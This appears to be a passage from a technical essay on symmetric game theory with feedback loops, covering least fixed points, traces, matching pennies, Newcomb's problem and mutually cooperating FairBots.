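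When one player is exactly one level above the other, she faces a fixed function from her choices to the opponent's responses, which is a continuation in the ordinary sense. Two players at the same level don't face such functions, because each is waiting for the other's policy. If two identical drivers both commit to going straight, they crash, and if each tries to reason one level above the other, their reasoning never ends. *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory* considers it a major fault of its framework that it doesn't support truly equal players.

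Nisan's post handles players at the same level with fixed points, requiring each player's beliefs about the other to be accurate. Two players who best-respond to each other's actions then reach a Nash equilibrium. Nisan also expects that suitable players one level higher can reach an outcome such that no other outcome is better for both, but the post leaves that construction and much of the mathematics for later. Nisan suspects that the higher levels might need a reflective oracle.

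### Wires that loop

Ghani and colleagues suggested another way to treat the players as equals. In an open game, the play function ignores values from the future. If it could use them, the forward and backward directions would be symmetrical and the theory would have both units and counits. But two components could then each depend on the other's output, so the theory would need a rule for loops, such as a *trace*, which feeds an output back in as an input. In the kind of category that matters here, the feedback works through fixed points, as *Itegories* (2025) explains. Ghani and colleagues thought this might lead to a more symmetrical theory with computable strategies.

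*The game semantics of game theory* builds such a theory. Every set of moves gets an extra element, ⊥, which means "no answer yet". To evaluate a loop, we start with ⊥ and apply the players' strategies repeatedly until the result stops changing. This gives the *least fixed point*, which may be a move or ⊥. Strategies must be functions that never retract an answer as their input becomes more definite, a condition that every computable function meets. Wires can then bend both ways, and a player's observation can depend on her own later action.

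The paper's example is a version of matching pennies in which each player's strategy can depend on the other's move. Let σ be the first player's strategy and τ the second's. The test for the first player asks whether the move that results from the loop maximises:

U₁(x, τ(x))

As in sequential play, τ stays fixed while the reply τ(x) varies. If the first player copies the second and the second always shows heads, the profile is an equilibrium. If the first player copies the second and the second does the opposite of the first, each waits for the other and the loop returns ⊥. This profile isn't an equilibrium, because either player would rather move first and lose than never finish.

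The same test gives the opposite result in Newcomb's problem (again a worked example) if a bent wire carries the agent's action back to a predictor that copies it. Taking one box is then worth 1000 and taking both is worth 1, so the agent takes one. This predictor satisfies the condition on the continuation because it responds to the move. But it sees the future, whereas Newcomb's predictor has only studied the agent. *The game semantics of game theory* describes mutual dependence of this kind as "causally absurd".

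Loops also show why self-reference sometimes fails. Carney (2026), in *Tracing the Loop*, studies feedback in stochastic maps, without reference to games. For a deterministic process, the trace adds up the fixed points of the loop, so it gives a proper probability distribution only if there is exactly one for every input. We can apply this to the loops above and to twins who copy each other:

| Loop | Moves consistent with the loop | Total from the trace | Least fixed point |
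|---|---|---|---|
| First copies, second always shows heads | heads | 1 | heads |
| First copies, second does the opposite | none | 0 | ⊥ |
| Each twin copies the other | C, D | 2 | ⊥ |

When the loop involves chance, Carney requires the average number of fixed points to be one. A second player who tosses a fair coin meets this requirement, since heads and tails each contribute ½ to the average.

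The last row shows the limits of the symmetrical theory for twins, since mutual cooperation can't be an equilibrium there. For cooperation to pass the first twin's test, the second twin's strategy must not answer D with C. It must therefore depend on the first twin's move, and it returns ⊥ until it receives that move. The first twin's strategy must wait for the second's move in the same way, so neither twin ever moves. Two FairBots face a similar circularity, because each will cooperate if the other does. Repeated evaluation gives ⊥ here too, but Löb's theorem provides a proof that both cooperate. To reproduce their cooperation, a traced theory would need another way of choosing among fixed points, and its components would have to pass programs or proofs along the wires as well as moves.
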